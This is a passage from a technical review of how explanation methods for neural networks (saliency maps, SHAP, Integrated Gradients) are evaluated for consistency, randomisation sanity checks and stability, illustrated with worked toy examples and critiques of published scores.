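ReCo is therefore 0.8. Fel and colleagues call the two shares the true positive and true negative rates, but those rates have different denominators from these shares. The true positive rate would be the share of S⁼ that lies below the threshold, and the true negative rate would be the share of S^≠ that lies above it. Using those rates, the best result in the example is 0.75, at a threshold of 0.2.

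The difference matters because Fel and colleagues want ReCo to be independent of the models' accuracy. More accurate models put more pairs into S⁼. If every distance in S⁼ occurred twice as often, ReCo as printed would rise from 0.80 to 0.89, although the two groups would be no better separated. ReCo computed with the ordinary rates would stay at 0.75.

The distance, 1 − |ρ|, also causes problems. Because it uses the absolute value of the correlation, an exactly reversed ranking counts as a perfect match, so (3,1,0) and (0,1,3) are at distance 0. The distance is never more than 1, so MeGe should never fall below 0.5. The published scores of 0.40 for the gradient and 0.36 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, therefore can't come from exactly the definitions in the paper.

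The ReCo scores still allow a rough comparison. The table combines the ImageNet results, listed in full in *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), with results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The last column is for *1-Lipschitz* networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does. RISE hides random parts of an image and, for each pixel, averages the model's scores when that pixel is visible. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

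| Explainer | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

SmoothGrad ranks last on ImageNet but first on the 1-Lipschitz networks. The two kinds of CIFAR-10 network were about equally accurate, so accuracy does not explain the jump in score from 0.15 to 0.90. The score depends on both the explainer and the type of model, and Fel presents it mainly as a way to find models with better explanations.

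In another experiment, Fel and colleagues damaged their models by adding noise to the parameters of up to 30% of the layers or by training on data with up to 30% wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased, while faithfulness correlation stayed about the same. Fel and colleagues treat this as a limitation of faithfulness scores. But if correctness means faithfulness, faithfulness correlation was right to stay the same, because an explainer can explain a bad model accurately. A score that falls because the model got worse is measuring something other than the correctness of the explanation.

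Another problem arises in ReCo's second group, because two models may make opposite predictions about a loan when one estimates a 51% chance of default and the other 49%. If their reasoning is almost identical, faithful explanations would be too, and ReCo would penalise them for being similar.

### How much the random seed matters

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the seed, and compared the gradients of randomly chosen models on the same test cases. As a baseline, they compared the gradients of one model on different, randomly chosen cases. If two models' explanations of the same case are no more alike than one model's explanations of two unrelated cases, changing the seed affects the explanation as much as changing the case does.

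The table shows the average top-5 overlap between two explanations. For the last column, Black and colleagues trained another set of models that differed only in which training example was left out.

| Dataset | Different cases, same model | Same case, different seeds | Same case, one training example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| US incomes | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
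| Epileptic seizures | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Doses of warfarin, a blood thinner | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

On the German credit dataset, two models shared only one or two of their top five features. Some features counted towards a prediction in one model and against it in another. A lender that retrained such a model might give the same applicant mostly different reasons, even without new data.

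The seizure models were about 97% accurate and all made the same prediction on 94% of cases, but their explanations of the same case overlapped no more than explanations of unrelated cases. Each case is a recording of brain activity with 178 measurements. Neighbouring measurements probably carry much the same information, so networks may be able to rely on different ones.

Averaging several models makes the explanations more alike. Suppose each model's attribution is a shared pattern plus some variation of its own, and the variation is independent from one model to the next. If r is the correlation between the attributions of two single models, the correlation between two averages of n models each is

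rₙ = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

because averaging divides the variance of the independent part by n. For German credit, r was 0.28. This formula predicts 0.66 with five models and 0.85 with fifteen. Real models won't fit the assumptions exactly, but the effect that Black and colleagues observed was large: averaging roughly doubled agreement on the main measures.

Their *selective ensembles* also withhold a prediction when the vote among the models is too close. In their tests, the remaining predictions never conflicted, and leaving out the close cases made the explanations even more consistent. But an ensemble of ten models left 29% of cases undecided on the German credit dataset, compared with at most about 6% on the others.

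Training many models is expensive. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, looked for cheaper ways to get the same benefit on five financial datasets. One is to add small random changes to the parameters of a trained network and average the resulting copies. Another relies on a discovery about neural networks, that a curve can often connect two trained networks in the space of possible parameters so that every point along it is also a good network. If the two sets of parameters are ω₁ and ω₂, the curve is

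φ(t) = (1 − t)² ω₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² ω₂, with t between 0 and 1

where training chooses θ to keep the error low along the whole curve. Networks sampled from the curve then join the average at little extra cost. For a fixed number of fully trained models, combining the two techniques improved the similarity of explanations by up to five times as much as ordinary averaging. Ley and colleagues also checked that their SHAP estimates had settled down before comparing models, so that the explainer's own randomness did not pass for an effect of the seed.

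However, an average explanation describes the average model. If one network relies entirely on postcode and another entirely on income, their average relies on both equally. An explanation that gives postcode and income equal weight is then correct for the average model but wrong for both networks. A lender can use it honestly only if the average model makes the decisions.

### Scores for language models and training checkpoints

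Explanations of language models also vary with the seed. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025) covers explanations that give each word of a text a relevance score. Earlier work summarised the variation with a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the systematic part of the scores with the part that depends on the training run. Bogaert and colleagues found cases where this ratio does not properly reflect the relative differences in relevance between words, which readers are likely to notice.

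Bogaert and colleagues prefer to correlate each explanation with the average explanation over many training runs. Correlation ignores the absolute size of the scores, so they recommend it for comparing many training set-ups, and box plots of individual words' scores for examining a particular model. They also use cross-validation so that no explanation is compared with an average it helped to form, since that would make the correlation look too high.

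One version of the reliability index from Sengupta and colleagues, 1/(1 + Δ), compares explanations from successive checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) or from models retrained with different seeds. Two checkpoints from late in training have nearly the same parameters and usually behave in nearly the same way, while networks trained from different seeds can end up with very different parameters. It is therefore much more reasonable to expect similar explanations from late checkpoints than from retrained models.

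The published results are hard to trust. On three datasets (brain activity, movement sensors and Norwegian electricity demand), random attributions changed less between checkpoints than those of DeepLIFT, an explainer that compares a network's activity on an input with its activity on a baseline input. On two of the three, random attributions also changed less than those of Integrated Gradients.

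| Explainer | Brain activity | Movement sensors | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| SHAP | 0.84 | −0.29 | 0.56 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Random attributions | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

These are average distances, so lower should mean more reliable. SHAP's −0.29 is an error, since a distance can't be negative, and it would give an index of 1.41 on a scale that ends at 1. Even without that error, the score is a poor guide to which explainer to use, because it ranks random numbers ahead of DeepLIFT on every dataset. Sengupta and colleagues describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

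### Equally accurate models can have different reasons

Even "necessary" is too strong when the change is a retrained model. Suppose postcode and income, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in a lender's data. The original model is f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂. After retraining, the lender gets

g(x) = x₁ + 3x₂

Each applicant in the data gets the same score from both models, and both return 4 at (1,1,1). With a baseline of zeros, the correct attribution is (3,1,0) for f and (1,3,0) for g. An applicant who moved to an area with a postcode value one unit lower, with no change in income, would lose 3 points under f and only 1 under g, so the explanations should differ. The Euclidean distance between the two explanations is 2.83 for an explainer that gets both models right and 0 for the constant explainer, which gets both wrong.

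Black and colleagues prove that the gap can be far wider than this. For any two-class classifier and almost any unrelated bounded function, there is a second classifier that assigns the same labels as the first, but whose gradient equals that of the unrelated function everywhere except in a thin strip around the decision boundary. The proof adds a constant to the unrelated function where the label should be positive and subtracts one where it should be negative, which leaves the gradient unchanged.

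For example, with one feature, h(x) = x labels positive numbers as positive. So does a function equal to sin(x) + 2 above zero and sin(x) − 2 below it, with a steep join in between. At x = 3, the gradients of the two functions are 1 and −0.99, so they have opposite signs even though both are correct.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the second function, and the theorem concerns only the labels, not the scores behind them. But the experiments with seeds suggest that milder versions of the problem are common. Watson and colleagues also found that the final layers of their digit-recognition networks were very similar across seeds, while the middle layers had little in common. This fits the idea that the networks reach the same answers by different routes, but does not prove it, since networks can differ internally and still compute the same function.

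That last possibility points to a safer test. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the output for any input. Explanations of the two versions should then be identical, a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. If they differ, the explainer is responding to something that has no effect on the model's behaviour. No such conclusion follows for models that merely have the same accuracy, or even make the same predictions on a test set. (There is an impossibility theorem about correlated features, the source of the conflict in this example, which a later section covers.)

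Cross-model consistency is more useful for learning about the data than for explaining why one model made one decision. If a hundred networks trained to predict a disease all rely on the same gene, a biologist has a reason to study that gene. But a patient whose hospital uses a network that relies on the gene needs to be told so, even if only half of the networks do.

It is also possible to raise consistency without touching the explainer. In *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) train several networks together, along with a second model, the discriminator, that tries to guess which network an explanation came from. The networks minimise

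loss = Σᵢ [ error of network i on the task − β × error of the discriminator on network i's explanations ]

so they benefit from being accurate and from having explanations that the discriminator cannot tell apart. β sets the balance between the two aims. Consistency, on the 0-to-1 scale from their earlier paper, rose from 0.12 to 0.45 on a breast cancer dataset and from 0.02 to 0.10 on hospital records.

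The explainer was SHAP throughout, so the improvement came from changing the models and is not evidence that SHAP became more faithful. Watson and colleagues also warn that training can be unstable. The networks can fool the discriminator completely if every feature always gets the same importance, but then each network has to predict the same class for every input. Optimising a consistency score, or using it to weight explainers in a combination, carries the same risk, because the easiest way to be consistent may be to ignore the input.

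### Replacing learned parameters with random ones

The parameter randomisation test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It asks whether an explainer notices when the model stops knowing anything. In the three-feature example, replacing the weights (3, 1, 0) with random ones might produce

f(x) = −0.5x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.2x₃

The correct attribution at (1,1,1) changes from (3, 1, 0) to (−0.5, 2, 1.2), while the constant explainer still returns (0,0,1).

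Adebayo and colleagues randomised the parameters of a deep network in two ways. In the *cascading* version, they randomised one layer after another, from the output back towards the input, until the whole network was random. In the *independent* version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, which shows whether an explainer responds to that layer. After each step, they explained the same image again and compared the new heatmap with the original.

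They compared the heatmaps by eye and with Spearman correlation, ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the *structural similarity index* (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical.

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, summarise the results of the independent version for an image network called Inception v3:

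| Explainer | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Heatmap changed with every layer: pass |
| Grad-CAM | Heatmap changed with every layer: pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Heatmap stayed much the same for some layers: fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Heatmap stayed much the same for some layers: fail |
| Gradient × input | Looked similar, but numerical similarity fell: no clear verdict |
| Integrated Gradients | Looked similar, but numerical similarity fell: no clear verdict |

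Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation heatmap by Grad-CAM's. Heatmaps from both methods tend to look sharp and convincing. Fel, who repeated the cascading test, notes that some explainers still produce coherent pictures when the whole network is random. The pictures resemble the output of a program that traces the outlines of objects. Such a program could make an attractive heatmap of a dog without using the network at all, so the test exposes a case where a heatmap can be plausible without being faithful to the network.

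The verdicts are unclear because Gradient × input multiplies by the input, and Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero for every model, trained or random, so part of the photograph's outline remains in the explanation. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a feature that already equals its baseline contributes nothing to the change in output, whatever the model's parameters are. Fel and colleagues found the same effect in retrained models, where multiplying by the input made both methods' MeGe scores better than they should be.

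### Where to draw the line between pass and fail

Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for how much a heatmap has to change, and judged the results from a few images. Sriram and Conati propose a fixed rule. For each layer and image, they define sensitivity as 1 minus the SSIM between the original heatmap and the heatmap produced after randomising that layer. This is sensitivity to the model's parameters, where high values are good, not the sensitivity to small input changes used earlier. They average it over all layers and images, and an explainer passes if the average is at least 0.01.

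This threshold comes from research on image quality, in which people rated pictures with an SSIM of 0.99 or more as excellent matches. It is very lenient, because an explainer can pass even if most people would barely notice how randomisation changed its heatmaps.

Averaging over layers weakens the rule further. For a single image, Sriram and Conati require an explainer to respond to every layer, reasoning that if randomising a layer has no effect, the explainer is not using that part of the model. But if nine layers of a ten-layer network have a sensitivity of 0 and one has a sensitivity of 0.2, the average is 0.02, twice the threshold. An explainer that ignores nine of the ten layers would therefore pass on the dataset as a whole.

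### Criticisms and revised tests

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes deeper problems that a stricter threshold would not solve. It reports that the explainers that do best on randomisation tests often differ from those that do best when researchers alter the input and measure the effect on the output.

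Uninformative explanations can score very well on the randomisation test. If an explainer returns random noise, its heatmaps before and after the model is randomised have nothing in common, which counts as an excellent result. Noise also inflates the scores of partly accurate explainers, such as the gradient.

The other reason is that randomising the upper layers of a network changes less than one might think. The lower layers still work as before, so the units that responded strongly to the image still do. Suppose two units feed into the output, with activations of 5 and 1, and the evaluator replaces their weights with independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The first unit contributes 5w₁ and the second w₂. The probability that the first contribution is larger in size is

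P(|5w₁| > |w₂|) = (2/π) × arctan(5) ≈ 0.87

In 87% of cases, the unit that was more active before randomisation is still the more important one afterwards, so a faithful heatmap should keep highlighting the part of the image that activates that unit. An explainer that produces such a heatmap may score worse than one whose heatmap changes completely. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation tests are unsuitable for ranking explainers.

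In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) try to repair the test. Their *Smooth* version averages explanations over many noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces how much an explainer's noise raises its score. Averaging cannot remove the second problem, because strongly activated units keep their influence however smooth the heatmaps are.

Their *Efficient* version drops the similarity measures. It randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the explanation becomes more complex, or roughly, more disordered. Complexity should rise because a trained network relies on some parts of an image much more than others, while a random network has no such pattern. The test catches both of the useless explainers discussed so far. The constant explainer's output doesn't change, so its complexity cannot rise, and an explainer that returns noise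 is just as disordered before as after. But the test works only if a correct explanation of a random network is more complex than one of the trained network, which will not hold for every model and image.

A clear failure is still strong evidence against an explainer. If randomising a layer changes how the network uses an input and the heatmap stays the same, the heatmap can't be a faithful account of both versions. The evaluator has to confirm that the network's behaviour did change, though, and randomising a layer that matters little to the prediction may not change it much. (Some newer tests mask groups of parameters instead, and compare how far the explanation moves with how far the prediction does.)

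Passing the randomization test shows only that the output depends on the parameters in some way or is noisy. Also requiring an explainer to be consistent across identical models would rule out noise, but not every wrong answer. For example, an explainer could find the correct attribution and then reverse the list. For 3x₁ + x₂, with a third input that the model ignores, it would return (0,1,3) instead of (3,1,0). It would return the same answer whenever retraining produced the same weights, and its output would change as much as the correct attribution when the weights were randomized. It would therefore pass both tests while listing repayment history, which the model ignores, as the main reason for the lending decision.

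## Comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the prediction

Comparing explanations across retrained models can blame an explainer for differences between the models. Input stability has a similar problem even though the model stays fixed, because one model can use different reasons for neighbouring inputs. Take a small network with two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, 3x₁ + x₂) − max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂)

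For positive inputs, the function equals 3x₁ + x₂ when x₁ is smaller than x₂, and x₁ + 3x₂ when x₁ is larger. Moving from (0.95, 1, 1) to (1.05, 1, 1) raises the prediction only from 3.85 to 4.05, but the gradient switches from (3,1,0) to (1,3,0). Both gradients are correct, but the Lipschitz ratio is 2.83/0.1, or about 28, while the explainer that always returns (0,0,1) gets 0, the best possible score.

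Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, object to the Lipschitz score because it assumes that a model behaves the same way on similar inputs. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on a toy dataset and added noise to test points. All the noisy copies kept their predicted class, but some activated the hidden units much as points from the other class did. An explainer that reflected this change would get a worse stability score.

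The opposite error is also possible, because a good stability score may reflect the smoothness of the model more than the quality of the explainer. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that smoother prediction functions allow stronger stability guarantees for explainers such as SHAP and RISE.

### Discarding neighbours with a different prediction

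The simplest correction is to keep only neighbours that the model puts in the same class as the original input. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, measured how many neighbours this leaves. They altered about 70,000 images in five ways and ran four networks on the originals and the altered copies. On average, the predicted class stayed the same in 34.5% of cases after added noise and 30.9% after a 15-degree rotation, but in 1% or less after a 20-pixel shift, extra brightness or heavy JPEG compression.

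These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not retrain them for the other two datasets, so many of the original predictions meant little. Their figures also conflict with one another. They report an average survival rate of 63.3% for ImageNet, but the average would be only 41% even if every kind of alteration had reached its highest published rate.

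Requiring the predicted class to stay the same is also a weak condition. A loan model can reject an applicant both before and after a change while its estimate of the chance of default falls from 95% to 55%. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge this and suggest limiting the change in confidence, as Tolay does. Neither filter would help with the two-unit network, because its prediction hardly changes when the reasons for it switch.

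### Relative stability

Agarwal and colleagues keep the same-class filter and then divide the change in the explanation by a change in the input, in the model's hidden units or in its output. They measure the change in the explanation feature by feature, as a proportion of the original attribution:

A = ‖(φ(x′) − φ(x)) / φ(x)‖

Each score is the largest ratio among the neighbours x′, and lower is better:

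Relative input stability = max A / max( ‖(x′ − x)/x‖, ε )

Relative representation stability = max A / max( ‖(L(x′) − L(x))/L(x)‖, ε )

Relative output stability = max A / max( ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖, ε )

L(x) is the list of hidden-unit values in a chosen layer, and h(x) is the list of *logits*, the class scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

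In the two-unit network, the gradient's first entry falls by two thirds and its second triples, so A is 2.11 if we leave out the third feature, whose attribution is always zero. The input changes by about 10.5%, and the output by 0.2. Before the max(0, ·) step, the first hidden unit goes from 3.85 to 4.15, and the second goes from −0.1 to 0.1, a change of 200%.

| Score | Change in explanation | Divided by | Result |
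|---|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | 2.11 | 0.105 | 20.0 |
| Relative output stability | 2.11 | 0.2 | 10.5 |
| Relative representation stability | 2.11 | 2.00 | 1.05 |

Only the representation score accounts for the change in how the model reaches its prediction. But it also depends on details that don't affect the model's behaviour. Suppose the network had a third hidden unit whose value rose from 0.01 to 1 but which had no connection to the output. Adding this unit would leave the prediction and the correct explanation unchanged for every input, yet the score would drop from 1.05 to about 0.02.

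The output score is badly misleading when the prediction doesn't change. In the original example, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, moving from (1,1,1) to (1.1, 0.7, 1) leaves the prediction at 4. The correct attribution changes from (3,1,0) to (3.3, 0.7, 0), so A is 0.316, again ignoring the third feature. With ε set to one millionth, the output score is about 316,000. The constant explainer still gets 0 on all three scores because its explanation never changes.

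Dividing by each attribution also causes problems. For the third feature, the formula gives 0/0. Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, uses a constant of one millionth to avoid division by zero, but very small attributions remain a problem. If random variation moves an attribution from 0.001 to 0.002, that 100% change counts ten times as much as a rise from 3 to 3.3 in the most important feature's attribution.

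*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* avoids this by dividing the length of the whole change in the attribution by the length of the whole attribution, and doing the same for the input. When the input moves from (1, 1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9, 1), the explanation changes by 10% and the input by 8.2%, so the ratio is 1.22.

This version can reverse a comparison. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-101 network, SmoothGrad had a maximum sensitivity of 0.139 and Integrated Gradients 0.687, so SmoothGrad looked about five times as stable. On relative input stability, where lower is also better, SmoothGrad scored 102 and Integrated Gradients 30. The paper's own explainer had a maximum sensitivity about 8,000 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients, but its relative score was only 28 times lower. Much of its apparent advantage in maximum sensitivity probably came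 from the smaller values in its explanations.

The same paper separates two sources of change. Its explainer follows a path from the baseline to the input and divides each small change in output, δf, among the features, with feature i receiving a share wᵢ. When the input moves slightly, the attribution changes by roughly

Δφᵢ ≈ Σ [ wᵢ × Δ(δf) + Δwᵢ × δf ]

where Δ is the effect of moving the input and the sum covers the steps along the path. The first term comes from changes in the model's output, and the paper treats its upper limit as the amount of change a faithful explainer should show. The second comes from dividing the output differently. It would be a mistake to treat the second term as pure error, though, because a model that switches from relying on postcode to relying on income ought to produce different shares. The paper accepts that both terms carry information.

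Agarwal and colleagues tested their scores on German credit, US income and COMPAS data, with 50 noisy neighbours for each of 100 test cases. SmoothGrad was the most stable of seven explainers on the representation and output scores, by 12.7% on average. Agarwal and colleagues also argue that relative input stability is always below a multiple of relative representation stability. None of their experiments broke this limit, but their proof does not hold in general, because it treats feature-by-feature proportions as ratios of the lengths of whole vectors. For the two inputs to the two-unit network, the limit is about 8.6, but relative input stability is 20.

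### Local Surrogate Stability

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, found a way to catch the constant explainer. They turn each explanation into a simple local model, or *surrogate*, which predicts the output at any nearby point z:

E_x(z) = f(x) + φ(x)·(z − x)

For an input x and a neighbour x′, they compare the two surrogates at the midpoint m. *Local Surrogate Stability* is the largest disagreement relative to the distance between the inputs, so lower is better:

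LSS(x) = max over x′ of |E_x(m) − E_x′(m)| / ‖x′ − x‖

In the two-unit network, the midpoint of the two inputs is (1,1,1). From the first input, the gradient predicts an output of 3.85 + 3 × 0.05 = 4.00. From the second, it predicts 4.05 − 1 × 0.05 = 4.00. The surrogates agree, so the ratio is 0, although the two explanations are very different. The constant explainer predicts 3.85 from one side and 4.05 from the other, a ratio of 2. (The gradient's perfect score depends on the model switching exactly at the midpoint. If it switched elsewhere between the inputs, the ratio could be as high as 1.)

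Writing out the two surrogates shows why this works. The disagreement at the midpoint equals

| ½(φ(x) + φ(x′))·(x′ − x) − (f(x′) − f(x)) |

Local Surrogate Stability measures the gap between the output change implied by the average of the two explanations and the actual output change. It is therefore close to infidelity, and tests faithfulness as much as self-consistency. It can also miss a large inconsistency. For the function 3x₁ + x₂, an explainer that returned (5, 1, 0) at (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) at (1.1, 1, 1) would get a perfect score of 0 for that pair, because its errors cancel in the average.

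Xu-Darme and colleagues tested nine explainers on 50 photographs, using the ResNet-50 network. Two were deliberately useless. One highlights everything except the top left corner of every image, and the other always highlights the centre. For each photograph, they drew 50 neighbours at random and another 50 by an adversarial method, which looks for small changes that sharply lower the score of the predicted class.

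| Explainer | Lipschitz, random | Lipschitz, adversarial | LSS, random | LSS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.64 | 10.51 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 8.99 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.99 | 38.77 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9.05 | 26.35 | 0.21 | 1.29 |
| Everything but the corner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.70 | 3.18 |
| Always the centre | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.42 |

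The two useless explainers rank first on the Lipschitz score but last among these six on Local Surrogate Stability. With adversarial neighbours, Guided Backpropagation does only slightly better than an explainer that always highlights the centre.

Xu-Darme and colleagues then checked whether each stability score ranked the seven serious explainers in the same order as six measures of correctness. The average rank correlation was 0.49 for the Lipschitz score and 0.73 for Local Surrogate Stability. But two of the six measures use the same surrogates as Local Surrogate Stability, and it agreed perfectly with both. Without those two, the averages fall to 0.33 and 0.59. Local Surrogate Stability still does better, though seven explainers are too few to establish much.

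The surrogate also treats every attribution as a rate of change, which suits the gradient but not explainers that report total contributions. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (3, 1, 1), Integrated Gradients correctly returns (9, 1, 0), and at (3.1, 1, 1) it returns (9.3, 1, 0). The first feature's values are three times too steep when read as slopes, and the ratio is 6.15. The constant explainer never scores above 3.32 on this model, so it would score better than a correct explainer. An evaluator would have to divide each contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline before computing the ratio.

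### Output Similarity-based Robustness

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, leave the distance between explanations alone and change the choice of neighbours. A neighbour counts as similar only if it is close to the original and the model gives it nearly the same logit for the predicted class y:

S = { x′ : |f_y(x′) − f_y(x)| ≤ δ and ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ }

*Output Similarity-based Robustness*, or OSR, is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations of these neighbours:

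OSR(x) = average over x′ in S of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂

Lower scores mean more robustness. To show why ordinary noise is unsuitable, Kiourti and colleagues added random values between −0.05 and 0.05 to the pixels of an image. The network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. When they raised the limit to 0.06, it misclassified about 85%, though the copies were still numerically close to the original. With Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 copies were classified correctly.

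They find better neighbours with a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They train a new pair for each image they explain, using about 1,500 copies of that image as the real examples. Extra terms in the training objective control the class and the logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small colour photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

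The constraint on the logit is looser than the definition suggests. As printed, the extra term disappears only when the logit has fallen by at least δ, so it pushes images to the edge of the permitted range or past it. Kiourti and colleagues report that the generated images stayed within the range, but the range is wide. They show images with δ = 5. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148, so a prediction could drop from 99.9% to 87% confidence and still count as similar.

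Their main experiment compares well-trained networks with networks that had seen the training data only once or twice. The accuracies were 99.1% and 69.0% on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays. They reason that a score that measures the explainer should rank explainers in the same order for both kinds of network.

OSR did so on all three datasets, but sensitivity did not. Sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients as the least robust explainer for the good CIFAR-10 network and the fourth most robust for the bad one. It also ranked Guided Backpropagation third for the good X-ray network and last for the bad one.

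This is reasonable evidence that OSR depends less on the quality of the model. It doesn't show that the order is right, since the constant explainer would come first for every network. Like sensitivity, OSR favours explainers that produce small numbers.

The explainers that did worse on OSR tended to do better on faithfulness. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × input were among the less robust but had higher faithfulness correlation, which Kiourti and colleagues call fidelity. SmoothGrad was the second most robust and had the lowest fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. Another possible explanation is that the scores favour different kinds of attribution. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × input multiply by the input, so their attributions change whenever the input does. Fidelity is measured using a baseline, which suits explainers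 that report contributions relative to a baseline but may be unfair to SmoothGrad, which averages rates of change.

The three-feature example supports this. At (1.1, 0.7, 1), the prediction is exactly the same as at (1, 1, 1), so the new input counts as similar however small δ is. Yet the correct attribution moves from (3, 1, 0) to (3.3, 0.7, 0), a distance of 0.42, compared with 0.32 at (1.1, 0.9, 1), where the prediction does change. The applicant's postcode now counts for more and income for less, and the two changes cancel out in the prediction. OSR therefore penalises an explainer for correctly reporting both changes.

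Matching predictions are better evidence when a known symmetry of the model guarantees the match. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) builds two scores on this idea. For example, if a model adds two features, swapping them never changes the output. If the correct attribution for the input (2,1) is (2,1), then the correct attribution for the input (1,2) must be (1,2). The evaluator can undo the swap before comparing the attributions, and any remaining difference is a fault in the explainer. This works only for models with a symmetry, and an explainer that gives every feature the same number would still pass.

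### Sensitivity Consistency

*COSE* (2023) presents a metric for image heatmaps that requires explanations to be consistent and to change when the model's output does. It reports that these two requirements often conflict. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) combines them in one comparison, in which the features that matter most to the prediction should also affect the explanation most.

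Tan divides an image into patches and hides a random selection of them. The model makes a new prediction for the masked image, and the explainer explains it. The procedure repeats this with thousands of masks. Let Mᵢₖ be 1 if mask i leaves patch k visible and 0 if it hides it, let ΔPᵢ be the size of the change in the model's confidence, and let ρ(e, eᵢ) be the Spearman correlation between the original explanation and the new one. Each patch gets two totals:

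Prediction total for patch k = Σᵢ (1 − ΔPᵢ) × Mᵢₖ

Explanation total for patch k = Σᵢ ρ(e, eᵢ) × Mᵢₖ

A patch has a high prediction total if the prediction tends to stay about the same when the patch is visible, and a high explanation total if the explanation does. *Sensitivity Consistency* is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of totals. It is 1 if both sets rank the patches in the same order and about 0 for random explanations.

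For the three-feature model, we can hide one feature at a time by setting it to zero, and divide the output by 4 so that it looks like a probability.

| Feature hidden | New output | 1 − ΔP | Correct explanation | Correlation with (3,1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0,1,0) | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.75 | 0.75 | (3,0,0) | 0.87 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | (3,1,0) | 1 |

Each feature's total is the sum of the two rows in which it stays visible. The prediction totals are 1.75, 1.25 and 1.00, and the explanation totals are 1.87, 1.00 and 0.87. The features rank in the same order in both, x₁, x₂, x₃, so the correct explainer scores 1. The constant explainer gets no credit because its explanation never changes, which leaves its three totals equal, with no order to compare.

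However, the explainer that reverses the correct attribution did well on the earlier tests and also scores 1 here, because the score does not depend on which features an explanation marks as important. Sensitivity Consistency tests when an explanation changes, which is not enough to establish that it is faithful.

In the main experiments, Tan hid patches in 1,000 images from each dataset, using 5,000 masks per image. Most explainers averaged above 0.6 on MNIST, but scores were much lower on CIFAR-10. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units in each layer, fell from 0.609 to −0.012. DeepLIFT scored highest on CIFAR-10, at 0.351, and Grad-CAM scored 0.052, hardly better than random explanations. Tan attributes the decline to the greater complexity of the images and the model. The experiments can't separate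 these two causes, because the model changed along with the dataset, from a four-layer network for MNIST to the much deeper ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

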